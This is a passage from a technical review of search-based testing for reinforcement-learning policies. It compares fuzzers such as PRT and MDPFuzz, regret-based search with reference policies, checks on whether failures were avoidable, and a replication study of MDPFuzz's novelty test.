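This procedure tends to pick values near the ends of a range. Suppose a number runs from 0 to 1, and earlier inputs have used 0.2 and 0.7. The midpoint between them, 0.45, is 0.25 away from each. The upper end, 1, is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier value, so PRT chooses a value close to 1. If the middle of the range is the hardest part, PRT flips each half of the range, which moves values from the ends to the middle.

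PRT doesn't use the result of any test to choose the next one, so a tester could generate all the tests before running the first episode. The tester doesn't need a reward, a record of states or access to the policy's actions. With the reward-lowering rule, the tester needs the return of every test but doesn't need to know in advance what makes the task hard.

The table shows how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. CureFuzz is a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar behaviour and also uses the reward. QD (quality-diversity) searches for low returns across different types of behaviour. G-Model trains a generative model to produce test inputs. In Humanoid, Lin and colleagues switched off MDPFuzz's novelty test because it took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test.

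| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| *Failures per 100,000 random tests* | *226* | *164* | *56* | *112* |

PRT needed 58 to 87 percent fewer tests than random testing. It was also the fastest method in all four tasks. In MountainCar, for example, it took 2.2 seconds, while MDPFuzz took 4.7. G-Model found a MountainCar failure in only one of its 20 repetitions, and Lin and colleagues stopped the other 19 after 100,000 tests.

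MDPFuzz did best in MountainCar, where lower returns led towards failures. It did worst in Cart Pole, where the return was flat, and needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. It had started from inputs that all passed and changed them only slightly. If failures cluster together, such small changes are less likely to reach them than new random inputs are. In Humanoid, where MDPFuzz relied on the return alone, it was no faster than random testing.

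The counts for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz exclude the 2,000 random inputs that Lin and colleagues first generated, which the policy passed. At MountainCar's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would find 1.1 failures on average, and at least one about two times in three. A tester who had to run those 2,000 tests would therefore often have a failure before the search began. The 96 tests show that the return guided the search well after this preparation, but not that the search finds a first failure in fewer tests overall. In Cart Pole, counting the preparation would make MDPFuzz's result even worse.

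PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant in Humanoid, although its slowest run took 1,461 tests and QD's took 7,992. PRT's lead in the other tasks also depends on how well Lin and colleagues guessed where failures would occur. In MountainCar, they prioritized starting positions around −0.5, but the failures were around −0.3, and this was the task in which MDPFuzz needed fewer tests than PRT.

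The number of tests before the first failure also favours methods that spread their tests widely. A search that takes a long time to find one failure and then quickly finds 50 similar ones will do badly on this measure but well on total failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted total failures, which may explain some of the disagreement over Cart Pole. Kang and colleagues also counted failures within a fixed time, and MDPFuzz found the most in all three of their tasks. They credit this largely to MDPFuzz's speed, so the result is not clear evidence that the return guided the search well.

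Some tasks would be harder to set up for PRT, because it needs a lower and an upper limit for every number in the test input, and a hard value for each one separately. Lin and colleagues suggest that Cooperative Navigation is harder when the agents start close together, but the distance between agents depends on several numbers at once. They suggest larger obstacles for BipedalWalker and more vehicles for CARLA. In Pang and colleagues' versions, the test input doesn't set the size of the obstacles and there are always 100 vehicles, so a tester would have to redesign the test input before using these suggestions.

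### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

Where the failures occur also affects which method finds them. Lin and colleagues trained three policies for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar, using eight training algorithms in all. They ran up to 100,000 PRT tests on each policy and plotted the passes and failures.

Many failures formed blocks, connected regions where most inputs fail. The blocks tended to lie where Lin and colleagues had expected the task to be hard. Policies for the same task had blocks in similar places even when their training algorithms differed. This suggests that a tester can reuse knowledge of a task when testing different policies for it.

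Other failures were isolated points scattered among passing inputs, often away from the hard regions. PRT finds these only by spreading its tests evenly, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient. With 10,000 tests of a two-number input, an even grid has 100 values for each number, so it can miss a failing patch narrower than a hundredth of each range. Even a coarse grid is impossible for Humanoid, whose input has 47 numbers. Trying just two values for each would take 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, tests.

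A reward-lowering search can reach a block of failing inputs if the return drops on the way to it. A larger block is also easier to find, because many small mutations near its edge will cross into it. Around an isolated failure, the return may drop only in a tiny neighbourhood, or not at all before the policy fails. The search then has to land next to the failure by chance.

Concentrating on one block can leave others untested. In Cart Pole, QD found many failures but missed those in which the cart started near the left end of its range with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues report that more tests would hardly have helped, because QD keeps mutating the failures it has already found.

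### When episodes vary by chance

All of Lin and colleagues' tests used a fixed random seed. Where that is impossible, as in CARLA, two returns can differ by luck alone. Suppose the return of any input varies around its average with a standard deviation of *s*, following a normal distribution, and a mutant's true average is *d* points below its parent's. The search runs each of them once and keeps the mutant if its return is lower. The difference between two such returns has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so

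$$P(\text{keep the mutant}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. With *d* = 10 and *s* = 30, the probability is Φ(0.24), or about 0.59, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A mutant that is truly 10 points *higher* than its parent still has a 0.41 probability of entering the pool.

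Averaging *n* runs of each input reduces the noise, so *s* becomes *s*/√*n*. Ten runs raise the probability to about 0.77, and reaching 0.95 would take about 49. The tester can reuse the parent's average for later mutants, but every new mutant would still need 49 episodes instead of one.

The calculation assumes that the parent's first run was typical. If the stored return is below the parent's average, mutants that average less than the parent have less chance of entering the pool. For example, the earlier input averaged 280 but scored 262 in its only run. With *s* = 30, a mutant that averages 270 has a 39 percent chance of scoring below 262. If the search ran the parent again for each comparison, the mutant would have a 59 percent chance of scoring below the parent.

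The problem gets worse along a line of descent, because each mutant enters the pool by scoring below its parent. If the mutations in a line have no effect on the true average, the first mutant has a 1 in 2 chance of entering the pool. If it does, its own first mutant has a 1 in 3 chance, because it must score the lowest of three inputs with the same true average, and the next has a 1 in 4 chance. If all three get in, the stored return will have dropped by about 62 points on average when *s* = 30, although the policy does no worse on the last input than on the first. A later mutant that does lower the true average then has to score below an unusually low return to enter the pool.

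Gross and colleagues measured how large this kind of noise can be. Their genetic algorithm controlled only the agents' starting positions, while the simulator randomized the rest of the starting state in each episode. The positions accounted for 7.0 percent of the variance in return in Simple Spread with two agents, and 0.4 percent in Knight Wizard Zombies, a cooperative game. If returns are roughly normal, running two random sets of positions once each would correctly identify the set with the lower average return about 59 percent of the time in Simple Spread and 52 percent in Knight Wizard Zombies.

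The search results fit these estimates. In Simple Spread with two agents, the search raised the share of low-return episodes from 5.0 percent under random testing to 8.7 percent with a shared network, and from 5.0 to 15.0 percent with separate networks. In the zombie game, the shares under random testing and search were 5.2 and 5.7 percent with a shared network, and 5.9 and 6.4 percent with separate networks. Neither difference was statistically significant. A weak signal can evidently guide a search that makes many comparisons, but the signal in the zombie game was too weak.

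Most of this noise came from a test input that set only part of the starting state. Gross and colleagues expect the search would do better if the input set all of it. Fixing the random seed also removes the noise, but the search then covers only the chance events that this seed produces, and a failure it finds may disappear with another seed.

Repeated runs can help even when the return is flat. If a robot arm earns 1 point for success and 0 for failure, every successful run has the same return. But over 20 runs, an input with 19 successes averages 0.95, and one with 16 averages 0.80. The average return estimates how often the policy succeeds, so a search could lower it gradually. The search would have to keep inputs in the pool after an occasional failure, which MDPFuzz does not do with mutants, and each comparison would take 20 episodes or more.

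## Whether a low return is the policy's fault

The return can fall because the policy made a mistake or because the task became harder. The reward-lowering rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a delivery drone starts each episode in the air. It earns points for every parcel it delivers, and it fails if its battery runs out before it returns to base. Even a perfect policy delivers fewer parcels when the drone starts with less charge, so a search that can change the starting charge will keep mutants with less and less of it. Eventually the drone starts with too little charge to reach the base, and the search records repeated failures that don't reveal any mistake by the policy.

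### Solvable inputs

Pang and colleagues count a failure as a bug only if the starting state is valid and solvable. A state is valid if it can occur in the environment, and solvable if an optimal policy would complete the episode from it without failing. The drone with a nearly empty battery is in a valid state, but not a solvable one.

Pang and colleagues tried to keep every input solvable by limiting the mutations. In CARLA, the tested car starts at rest and the other vehicles are set up not to cause collisions, so the car could always avoid one by staying still. The agents in Cooperative Navigation also start at rest and apart from each other. In BipedalWalker, the flat ground between hurdles is meant to leave room for a capable walker. For ACAS Xu, they state that some sequence of actions always avoids the collision, but limiting the aircraft's speeds doesn't guarantee this, because two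 aircraft flying at normal speeds could still start too close together to turn away.

They don't report running a policy that solved these inputs, but they do give some indirect evidence for ACAS Xu. They hand-labelled the frames that led to collisions with actions that would have avoided the collision, then retrained the networks on those frames. A new twelve-hour search found 29 failures, compared with 139 before. Retraining can't help with an unsolvable input, so many of the original failures were probably avoidable.

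Whether an input is solvable also depends on the oracle. If a broken-down bus blocks the only road, a car can pass Pang and colleagues' test by stopping behind the bus. No policy could pass Kang and colleagues' oracle, which also requires the car to reach its destination.

### Regret

Instead of asking only whether a failure was avoidable, a tester can ask how much better another policy could have done. Regret is the best return achievable from an input minus the return that the tested policy gets:

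$$\text{regret}(x) = G^*(x) - G_\pi(x)$$

Here *G*\*(*x*) is the highest return that any policy could get from input *x*, and *G*_π(*x*) is the return of the tested policy. If episodes vary by chance, both are averages over many runs.

For example, a hospital robot earns 1 point for every metre it travels along a corridor. In input A, a locked door blocks the corridor after 25 metres, and the robot stops after 20. In input B, the corridor is clear for 300 metres, and the robot gets stuck after 60.

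| Input | Return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 300 | 240 |

A is the worse case by return, but B is worse by regret, since the robot in B missed four fifths of the points it could have earned. If A were a mutant of B, the reward-lowering rule would keep A because the return fell from 60 to 20, even though the regret also fell, from 240 to 5.

A policy can have high regret even when its failure was unavoidable. If every policy falls down a staircase at the end of corridor B, the input is unsolvable, but a robot that falls after 60 metres still has a regret of about 240. A robot that moves slowly and safely can also have high regret without failing. A search for high regret therefore still needs an oracle and a sensible reward function.

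The best possible return is usually unknown. A tester can instead run a second policy, called a reference policy, from the same input. The reference policy can't do better than the best possible return, so the difference between the two policies' returns is a lower bound on the regret:

$$G_{\text{ref}}(x) - G_\pi(x) \;\le\; G^*(x) - G_\pi(x)$$

If the reference policy gets 200 points from B, the estimated regret is 140, below the true regret of 240. A positive estimate like this shows that a better result was possible. If the reference policy gets only 50 points, the estimate is −10. A zero or negative estimate doesn't show that the tested policy did well, because the reference policy may just be weak. With several reference policies, the tester can use the highest estimate.

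The bound applies to average returns. In a simulator with random events, the reference policy may do better on a single run by luck, even if the tested policy's regret is zero.

### Checking failures with other policies

For each environment, Kang and colleagues chose a separately trained validation policy and counted a failure only if this policy succeeded from the same input. They used this test because they judged it impractical to check the validity of every CARLA input directly, as each one has 66 numbers subject to many unstated constraints.

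| Environment | Validation policy | Its failure rate on random inputs | Tested policy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | PPO | 0% | 1.1% |
| BipedalWalker | SAC | 0% | 1.6% |
| CARLA | CaRL | 2.5% | 7.2% |

PPO and SAC are training algorithms, and CaRL is a trained driving policy. The check is cheap, because only failures need a second episode.

It discards all unsolvable inputs, at least when episodes are repeatable, but also discards every real mistake that both policies make. If neither policy has learned to brake for a stationary lorry, it discards all collisions with stationary lorries.

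The failure rates limit how much this could matter on random CARLA inputs. If the tested policy failed on every input that the validation policy failed on, the check would discard 2.5 / 7.2, or about 35 percent, of the tested policy's failures. If the two policies failed independently, it would discard 2.5 percent. The true share is probably in between, since difficult traffic makes both policies more likely to fail. The share could be higher among failures found by a search, which can concentrate on inputs that are hard for both policies. Even a validation policy that never fails on random inputs could fail on the inputs a search finds.

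Chance can also make a policy seem at fault when it isn't. If traffic in CARLA behaves differently on the second run, the validation policy may succeed because it never faced the situation that caused the collision.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a whole set of policies. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, treats an input as solvable if at least one policy in the set passes. It also gives each input a difficulty score. If *k* of the *m* policies fail, the score is

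$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \begin{cases} k/m & \text{if } k < m \\ 0 & \text{if } k = m \end{cases}$$

With 15 policies, an input that 12 of them fail scores 0.8, and one that 14 of them fail scores 0.93. If all 15 fail, the score is 0, because no policy has shown that the input is solvable.

The experiments used small versions of four Atari games, with policies that all came from the same training script. An episode counted as a failure if it ended within the first ten steps. MDPFuzz ran on the best policy in each game until it had found at least 20,000 failures, which were then checked with a set of 15 policies. The confirmed solvable failures were also run on 20 other policies of similar strength.

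| Game | Failures confirmed as solvable | Average share of the 20 other policies that also failed on them |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74.3% | 42.1% |
| Breakout | 62.6% | 23.5% |
| Seaquest | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| Space Invaders | 38.3% | 87.7% |

The last column shows roughly how many real mistakes a single validation policy would discard. In Space Invaders, a policy chosen at random from the 20 would reject about 88 percent of the failures already known to be avoidable. In Breakout, it would reject about 24 percent. These policies probably share more weaknesses than Kang and colleagues' pairs, because they learned in the same way. Kang and colleagues also chose validation policies stronger than the tested ones. Still, the figures suggest that relying on one validation policy can mean discarding a large share of real mistakes.

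The unconfirmed failures are harder to interpret. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the inputs are unsolvable, since 15 strong policies failed on them, but they didn't prove that any of them are. In Space Invaders, most of the other policies failed even on the inputs that produced confirmed failures, so testing more policies might confirm quite a few more.

It is also unclear whether searching for low returns produced these doubtful inputs. Betten and colleagues ran another search that used the difficulty score as its goal, so the search was not rewarded for finding inputs that all 15 policies failed. The share of failures that were confirmed rose only to 49 percent in Space Invaders, and in Seaquest it was 80 percent, lower than with MDPFuzz. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the games and the mutations.

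The computation needed for the check grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each additional policy helps less. Going from two policies to three raises the highest possible difficulty score from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 15 to 16 raises it by only 0.004.

The score is designed for building a set of tests that developers can reuse on new policies, and is less suited to finding one policy's own mistakes. If the tested policy fails on an input that the other 14 pass, it is clearly at fault, but the input's difficulty is only 1/15. Betten and colleagues group inputs by the behaviour they cause and keep only the most difficult input in each group, so the method may well discard this input.

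### Starting from a known solution

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) first look for a reference trace (a sequence of actions that completes the task) and then test the policy from points along it. This method doesn't need a second trained policy.

They applied this to policies that play Super Mario Bros. The search for the trace works as follows:

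1. Try an action from the current state.
2. If the character survives, continue from the new state.
3. If the character dies, go back and try another action. If every action from a state leads to death, go back further.
4. Stop when the character reaches the goal.

The places where the search had to backtrack are useful for testing. For example, Mario may be at the edge of a pit, where jumping leads to the goal but taking another step leads to a fall. Tappler and colleagues call this a boundary state, one that is still survivable but where a single action can make death certain.

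Each test replays the trace up to a boundary state, or to a point a few steps before or after it, and then lets the policy take over. The policy fails the test if it dies within a set number of steps. The rest of the trace leads from the same point to the goal, so there is at least one way to survive.

In a game with random events, the search has to repeat each action to see its possible results. If the rarest result has a 10 percent chance of occurring, the search needs 22 repetitions for a 90 percent chance of seeing it. It has to do this for every action in every state it visits, which soon takes a lot of computation.

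This method misses failures that occur away from the trace. If the trace runs along the ground, the tests don't reveal mistakes that the policy makes on a platform above. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a suitable trace may be hard to find, and that even a good one may not pass through every dangerous situation. The method can also report failures in situations that the policy would never reach on its own. For example, a policy that always takes the platform may fail a test that starts at the edge of the pit.

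One of Tappler and colleagues' sets of tests deliberately leaves the trace *k* steps before a boundary state and tries every combination of *k* actions before the policy takes over. They exclude a test if these actions consistently end the episode, but some of the remaining tests may still be unsolvable. For example, Mario may have just stepped off the edge and still be in the air when the policy takes over, so the episode hasn't ended but no action can save him.

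### Comparing easier and harder inputs

The tested policy's behavior on other inputs can be evidence that a failure was avoidable. If the policy crashes on a quiet road but gets through the same road with an extra car on it, it should have been able to handle the quiet road too. Eniser, Gros and colleagues use this idea as a test oracle in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, and call an easier version of an input a relaxation.

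Let *s* be the harder input and *t* the easier one. Let *P*_π be the tested policy's probability of failure, and *P*\* the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the tested policy fails more often on the easier input, then

$$P_\pi(t) > P_\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can have a failure probability below the lowest possible one, and the third because *t* is at least as easy as *s*. The tested policy's failure probability on *t* is therefore higher than it needs to be.

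The same reasoning works for single runs with a fixed random seed. When the policy fails, the oracle makes up to 500 slightly harder versions of the input and runs the policy on them. If the policy passes any of these, the original failure was avoidable. An extended oracle starts from an input the policy passes and looks for failures on easier versions. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails on one input is unlikely to pass a much harder one.

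Eniser and colleagues tested this on Highway, a two-lane driving task simple enough that they could calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. With fixed seeds, the oracle confirmed an average of 71.2 of the policy's 79.8 avoidable failures per experiment, or 89 percent. When they compared failure probabilities instead, using 50 runs per input, the oracle confirmed 553.2 of 588.7 bugs, or 94 percent.

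In Lunar Lander, Eniser and colleagues found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, which shows how misleading a plain count of failures can be. Their figure doesn't apply directly to MDPFuzz, which changes only the craft's initial push. They had the craft take random actions before the policy took over, often in several rounds of up to 25 actions each, so it could already be in trouble when the policy started.

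The oracle discards mistakes that the policy makes consistently. If a car always swerves into the barrier when it sees a lorry, it will do so however many other cars the tester adds. The policy then never passes a harder version, so the oracle can't confirm the failure. A policy that crashes from every input would have no confirmed bugs. A second policy would easily expose a consistent mistake, provided it doesn't make the same one.

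The tester also has to be right about which input is easier. In Highway, a car can drive exactly as before when another car is removed, so removing one can't make the road harder. Eniser and colleagues lowered the ground in Lunar Lander to give the craft more time to land, and smoothed the terrain in BipedalWalker. These changes plausibly make the tasks easier, but this is less certain than in Highway. For example, if the craft can barely land before a step limit, lowering the ground could make landing in time impossible.

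### Searching for high regret

All these checks can remove unsolvable inputs after a search, but the search may have spent much of its time on them. Searching for high estimated regret instead of low return should reduce that time.

The idea comes from PAIRED, a training method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020. A generator creates the environments in which a policy learns, and is rewarded for those where a second policy gets a much higher return than the first. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both policies do badly there.

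*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses regret to test an already trained policy. Its method, MADRID, looks for weaknesses in TiZero, which learned to play simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days of training. A test input sets the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Each episode lasts at most 128 steps and ends if either side scores. A team gets 1 point for scoring, 0 if nobody scores and −1 for conceding.

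For reference policies, they used 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. Set aside a slot for each combination of a cell and a reference policy, 8,160 in all.
2. Fill some of the slots with random inputs.
3. Pick a stored input together with its reference policy, and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
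4. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from this position, and let TiZero play against itself. Subtract TiZero's average result from the reference policy's to estimate the regret.
5. Store the new input in the slot for its cell and reference policy if the slot is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the input already there. Go back to step 3.

On random inputs, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is generally the stronger player. After the search, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero on about 90 percent of the stored inputs. TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot at its own goal for no apparent reason. It also tended to shoot from narrow angles, whereas the reference policies first moved to a better position. Even the easiest bot was better than TiZero at passing to teammates with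 a good chance of scoring, so a reference policy doesn't have to be strong overall to reveal a weakness.

The 90 percent figure may be too high, because the game is random and each estimate averages only four repetitions. If TiZero and a reference policy each scored in half of their runs from some position and never conceded, they would be equally good there, but the estimated regret would still be 0.5 or more about 14 percent of the time. Each slot keeps the highest estimate from many attempts, so the stored estimates tend to be too high. Running the stored inputs again would show how many of the differences are real. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also presents MADRID and gives the same reason for using regret, which is that it directly measures how far a policy's decisions are from the best ones.

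Estimating regret against one reference policy takes twice as many episodes per mutant as estimating return with the same number of repetitions. MADRID runs eight episodes per mutant, four for each policy. Comparing every mutant with all 51 reference policies would take 208, which is a good reason to use only the one stored with the parent. The tester also needs access to reference policies. A developer can save earlier versions during training with almost no extra effort, but someone testing a finished product may not have them.

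Searching for low returns and running a reference policy only on the failures takes less computation. In Pang and colleagues' BipedalWalker search, which tested 6,602 mutants, this would have added about 124 episodes. It would remove unsolvable inputs from the list of failures, but the search could still waste time finding them.

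## Adding a test for novelty

Even if every failure on the list is avoidable, many of them may come from the same mistake. Suppose that when a warehouse robot starts with a heavy load, it takes one corner too fast and hits a shelf. Once the search finds this collision, the inputs that narrowly avoid it stay in the pool. A small change to one of these inputs can cause the collision, so they have high sensitivity scores and the search often picks them as parents. Most of the failures it finds from these parents are the same collision with a slightly different load.

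The reward-lowering rule also discards mutants that lead to new behaviour without lowering the return. If a mutant sends the robot down an aisle that no earlier test has used, but the robot earns as much reward as it did from the parent, the search drops the mutant and cannot mutate it further.

Such mutants can also enter MDPFuzz's pool by passing its novelty test, and Pang and colleagues expect this to keep the search from getting trapped in one region. But the test does not change how the search picks parents or which failures it lists.

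### How MDPFuzz measures novelty

The novelty test estimates how typical an episode is of the episodes so far. Under the Markov assumption, the probability of a sequence of states is the probability of the first state, multiplied by the probability of each later state given the one before it. The probability of a state given the one before it is the probability of the pair divided by the probability of the earlier state alone. This gives

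$$p(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_M) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

For example, a robot might always be either steady or wobbling. In earlier episodes it was steady 90 percent of the time. Of all pairs of successive states, 85 percent were steady both times, and each of the other three combinations made up 5 percent. An episode of four steady states has a probability of 0.9 × (0.85/0.9)³, or about 0.76. An episode that goes steady, wobbling, steady, wobbling has a probability of 0.9 × (0.05/0.9) × (0.05/0.1) × (0.05/0.9), or about 0.0014. The second episode is much less likely because the robot rarely switched between the two states, although it had been in both before.

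Real states consist of continuous numbers, such as positions and speeds, so Pang and colleagues use probability densities. The density at a point is high if many earlier states were close to it, and it can be greater than 1. They estimate it with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of *K* bell curves:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here φₖ is the weight of the *k*-th curve, μₖ is its centre, and Σₖ describes its width and shape. MDPFuzz uses one mixture for single states and another for pairs of successive states, with ten curves in each. An episode counts as novel if its density is below 0.01. The search then updates both mixtures so that similar episodes will get a higher density. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, an episode has a density of 0.008 and enters the pool. After the update, the same episode would have a density of 0.048,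 and a similar one could enter only by lowering the return.

Comparing each new episode with every stored one gets slower as the pool grows. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues found that this took 5 seconds per new episode with 100 stored episodes, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000. At 54 seconds each, twelve hours would allow only 800 mutants, even if the episodes themselves took no time. The density calculation took 0.25 seconds however many episodes came before, because the mixtures summarise all earlier episodes in a fixed set of parameters and each update adjusts running statistics instead of refitting the curves to all the data.

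The pair formula also keeps the mixtures small. A CARLA episode of 100 states with 17 numbers each has 1,700 numbers, but one mixture models only 17 at a time and the other models 34. (Seventeen numbers can't describe all 100 vehicles, so the Markov assumption is only approximately true of these recorded states.) The amount of computation still grows with the episode's length and the size of each state, which is why Lin and colleagues had to turn off the test for Humanoid.

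The fixed threshold is harder to justify. An episode of 100 states has 99 ratios in its product. Leaving aside the first factor, the density is about 0.01 if the ratios average 0.955, 0.00003 if they average 0.9, and 12,500 if they average 1.1. Small differences per step therefore put most episodes far above or far below the threshold. The density also depends on the units. If the state is a single position, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides the density at each step by 100, and the density of the whole episode by 100¹⁰⁰. Every episode would then probably count as novel, although the robot's behaviour was the same.

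### The original ablation

To see what the novelty test contributed, Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz with and without it (an ablation) for twelve hours on each of their models, starting both versions from the same random inputs. They report finding far fewer failures without the test.

In ACAS Xu, the two versions were close for the first four hours, and the complete version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight. The reward-only version ran out of inputs to mutate in this experiment, which the pseudocode can't explain, so part of the difference may come from that rather than from the novelty test.

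They also plotted the fitted mixtures for CARLA and found that the complete version covered a larger area. This is weak evidence of variety, because the plot uses the same measure of novelty that guided the search. A search that keeps low-density episodes will naturally spread out that density, so the larger area doesn't show that the car failed in more ways.

### Repairing the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce these results with the published code. Besides the bugs in Cooperative Navigation and BipedalWalker, they found that the code did not calculate novelty as the paper describes. It replaced every ratio above 1 with 1:

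$$p(s_0)\prod_{t}\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}\right)$$

They took this to be a deliberate simplification, and it may improve the test. Suppose an episode has 98 ordinary steps with a ratio of 1.2 and one very unusual step with a ratio of one in a million. Without the cap, as in the paper, the product is about 57, so the episode counts as familiar. With the cap, the product is one in a million, so the episode counts as novel.

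The code also updated the single-state mixture with only the first state of an episode, and the pair mixture with 10 percent of the states. Pang and colleagues told them this was a good trade-off between speed and accuracy. The settings also differed between environments. For example, the code for Cooperative Navigation used one bell curve in each mixture, while the paper's experiments used ten. Pang and colleagues confirmed the original values and said they had later changed the code for testing and debugging.

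Mazouni and Gotlieb restored these values, repaired the bugs and wrote the missing reward-only versions. They ran each search three times for twelve hours, or 24 hours in CARLA. The reward-only search found more failures in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Cooperative Navigation, and MDPFuzz found more in CARLA. MDPFuzz had found more failures in Cooperative Navigation before they repaired both bugs.

Speed accounts for part of this. Outside CARLA, the reward-only search took less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. In CARLA, where each episode takes much longer, it took 16 hours to run as many as MDPFuzz ran in 24. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked for the missing reward-only versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing the one condition that lets novel mutants into the pool. That version still calculates every density but ignores it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that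 the original ablation used such a version, which would have made the reward-only search look much slower than it is.

### Seven tasks with equal numbers of tests

For the second part of the replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both searches from the paper's pseudocode, without the cap or the other shortcuts. They added random testing and three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi. In Taxi, the policy drives a taxi around an 18-by-13 grid to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. It fails if it hits a wall or takes an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't in the taxi.

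Every method was allowed 5,000 tests of the policy, so the slow novelty test did not reduce that number. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran each method five times, or three times in CARLA, and compared the medians.

| Task | Repaired original code, equal time | New implementation, equal number of tests | Both searches against random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Reward-only ahead | Reward-only found 175% more | More failures |
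| CARLA | MDPFuzz ahead | Reward-only found 33% more | More failures |
| BipedalWalker | Reward-only ahead | No clear difference | More failures |
| Cooperative Navigation | Reward-only ahead | No clear difference | More failures |
| Cart Pole | Not run | No clear difference | More failures |
| Taxi | Not run | No clear difference | More failures |
| Lunar Lander | Not run | No clear difference | About the same |

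Reward-only search found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, but the numbers were similar in five of them. In ACAS Xu it found 2.75 times as many, though its results there varied widely between runs. Mazouni and Gotlieb's conclusion that it "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz is therefore true of its running time, but not of the number of failures it found.

The novelty test more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. MDPFuzz spent longer calculating densities than running the policy. Pang and colleagues had called the overhead small, which is true only when the simulator is slow.

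MDPFuzz might have done badly because its settings were wrong, so Mazouni and Gotlieb tried others. They raised the novelty threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, which made no substantial difference. A small effect is to be expected because the threshold applies to a product. In an episode of 100 states, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 raises the critical average ratio only from about 0.955 to 1. They also tested 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and the speed at which the mixtures adapt. Smaller values helped slightly in some tasks, but no combination was best overall or made the novelty test worth the extra computation.

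#### The tie in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander was the only task in which neither search did better than random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb first suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the inputs, which would leave nothing to guide a search. The input has only two numbers, so they checked this by running the policy on an even grid of four million inputs and mapping the failures.

Failures were much denser in some regions than in others, especially in one corner of the map, so a search that moved towards the dense regions should have beaten random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb take the tie as a sign that the mutations explore the input space poorly, but they leave the cause open. Misleading returns are one possible cause, since Lin and colleagues found safe landings with low returns in the middle of their own map.

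Random variation may also have obscured a small advantage for the search. The policy failed on about 0.5 percent of inputs, so 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures, typically varying by about five from run to run. With five runs per method, a search that found 10 percent more failures would be hard to distinguish from random testing.

#### How far the result reaches

The equal-test experiment is good evidence that this density test does not help find more failures. It removes the effect of running time, includes tasks as different as driving and balancing a pole, and agrees with most of the results from the repaired code. It also shows that a slow reward-only version can't fully explain the original ablation. If both versions had run at the same speed, reward-only search should still have found about as many failures as MDPFuzz.

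The new implementation's budget of 5,000 tests is short, however. In the original ACAS Xu run, MDPFuzz tested about 160,000 mutants in twelve hours, so it had probably tested about 54,000 by the time the novelty test seemed to make a difference. The repaired original code ran for the full twelve hours, and reward-only search was still ahead in ACAS Xu, but this comparison used only three runs.

The CARLA results are less clear. MDPFuzz was ahead with the repaired code and behind with the new implementation. The two versions calculate novelty differently, and the cap on the ratios might explain the change. But the number of tests also differed, and each comparison used only three runs.

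A novelty test is mainly meant to help a search find different kinds of failure, but the replication measured the number of failures. A search that finds ten different mistakes may be more useful than one that finds 30 copies of the same mistake. Mazouni and Gotlieb also plotted the failures in two dimensions, using a method that places similar inputs close together. In four tasks, the failures from all three methods were evenly mixed. In CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, the failures from random testing were widely scattered, while those from both searches formed clusters. The density test evidently did not stop MDPFuzz from concentrating on a few regions in those two tasks. The plots reduce inputs of up to 406 numbers to two, so they are only a rough guide.

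Kang and colleagues cite the replication as their reason for testing an updated version of MDPFuzz. Other researchers keep the idea of novelty but measure it differently.

### Curiosity instead of density

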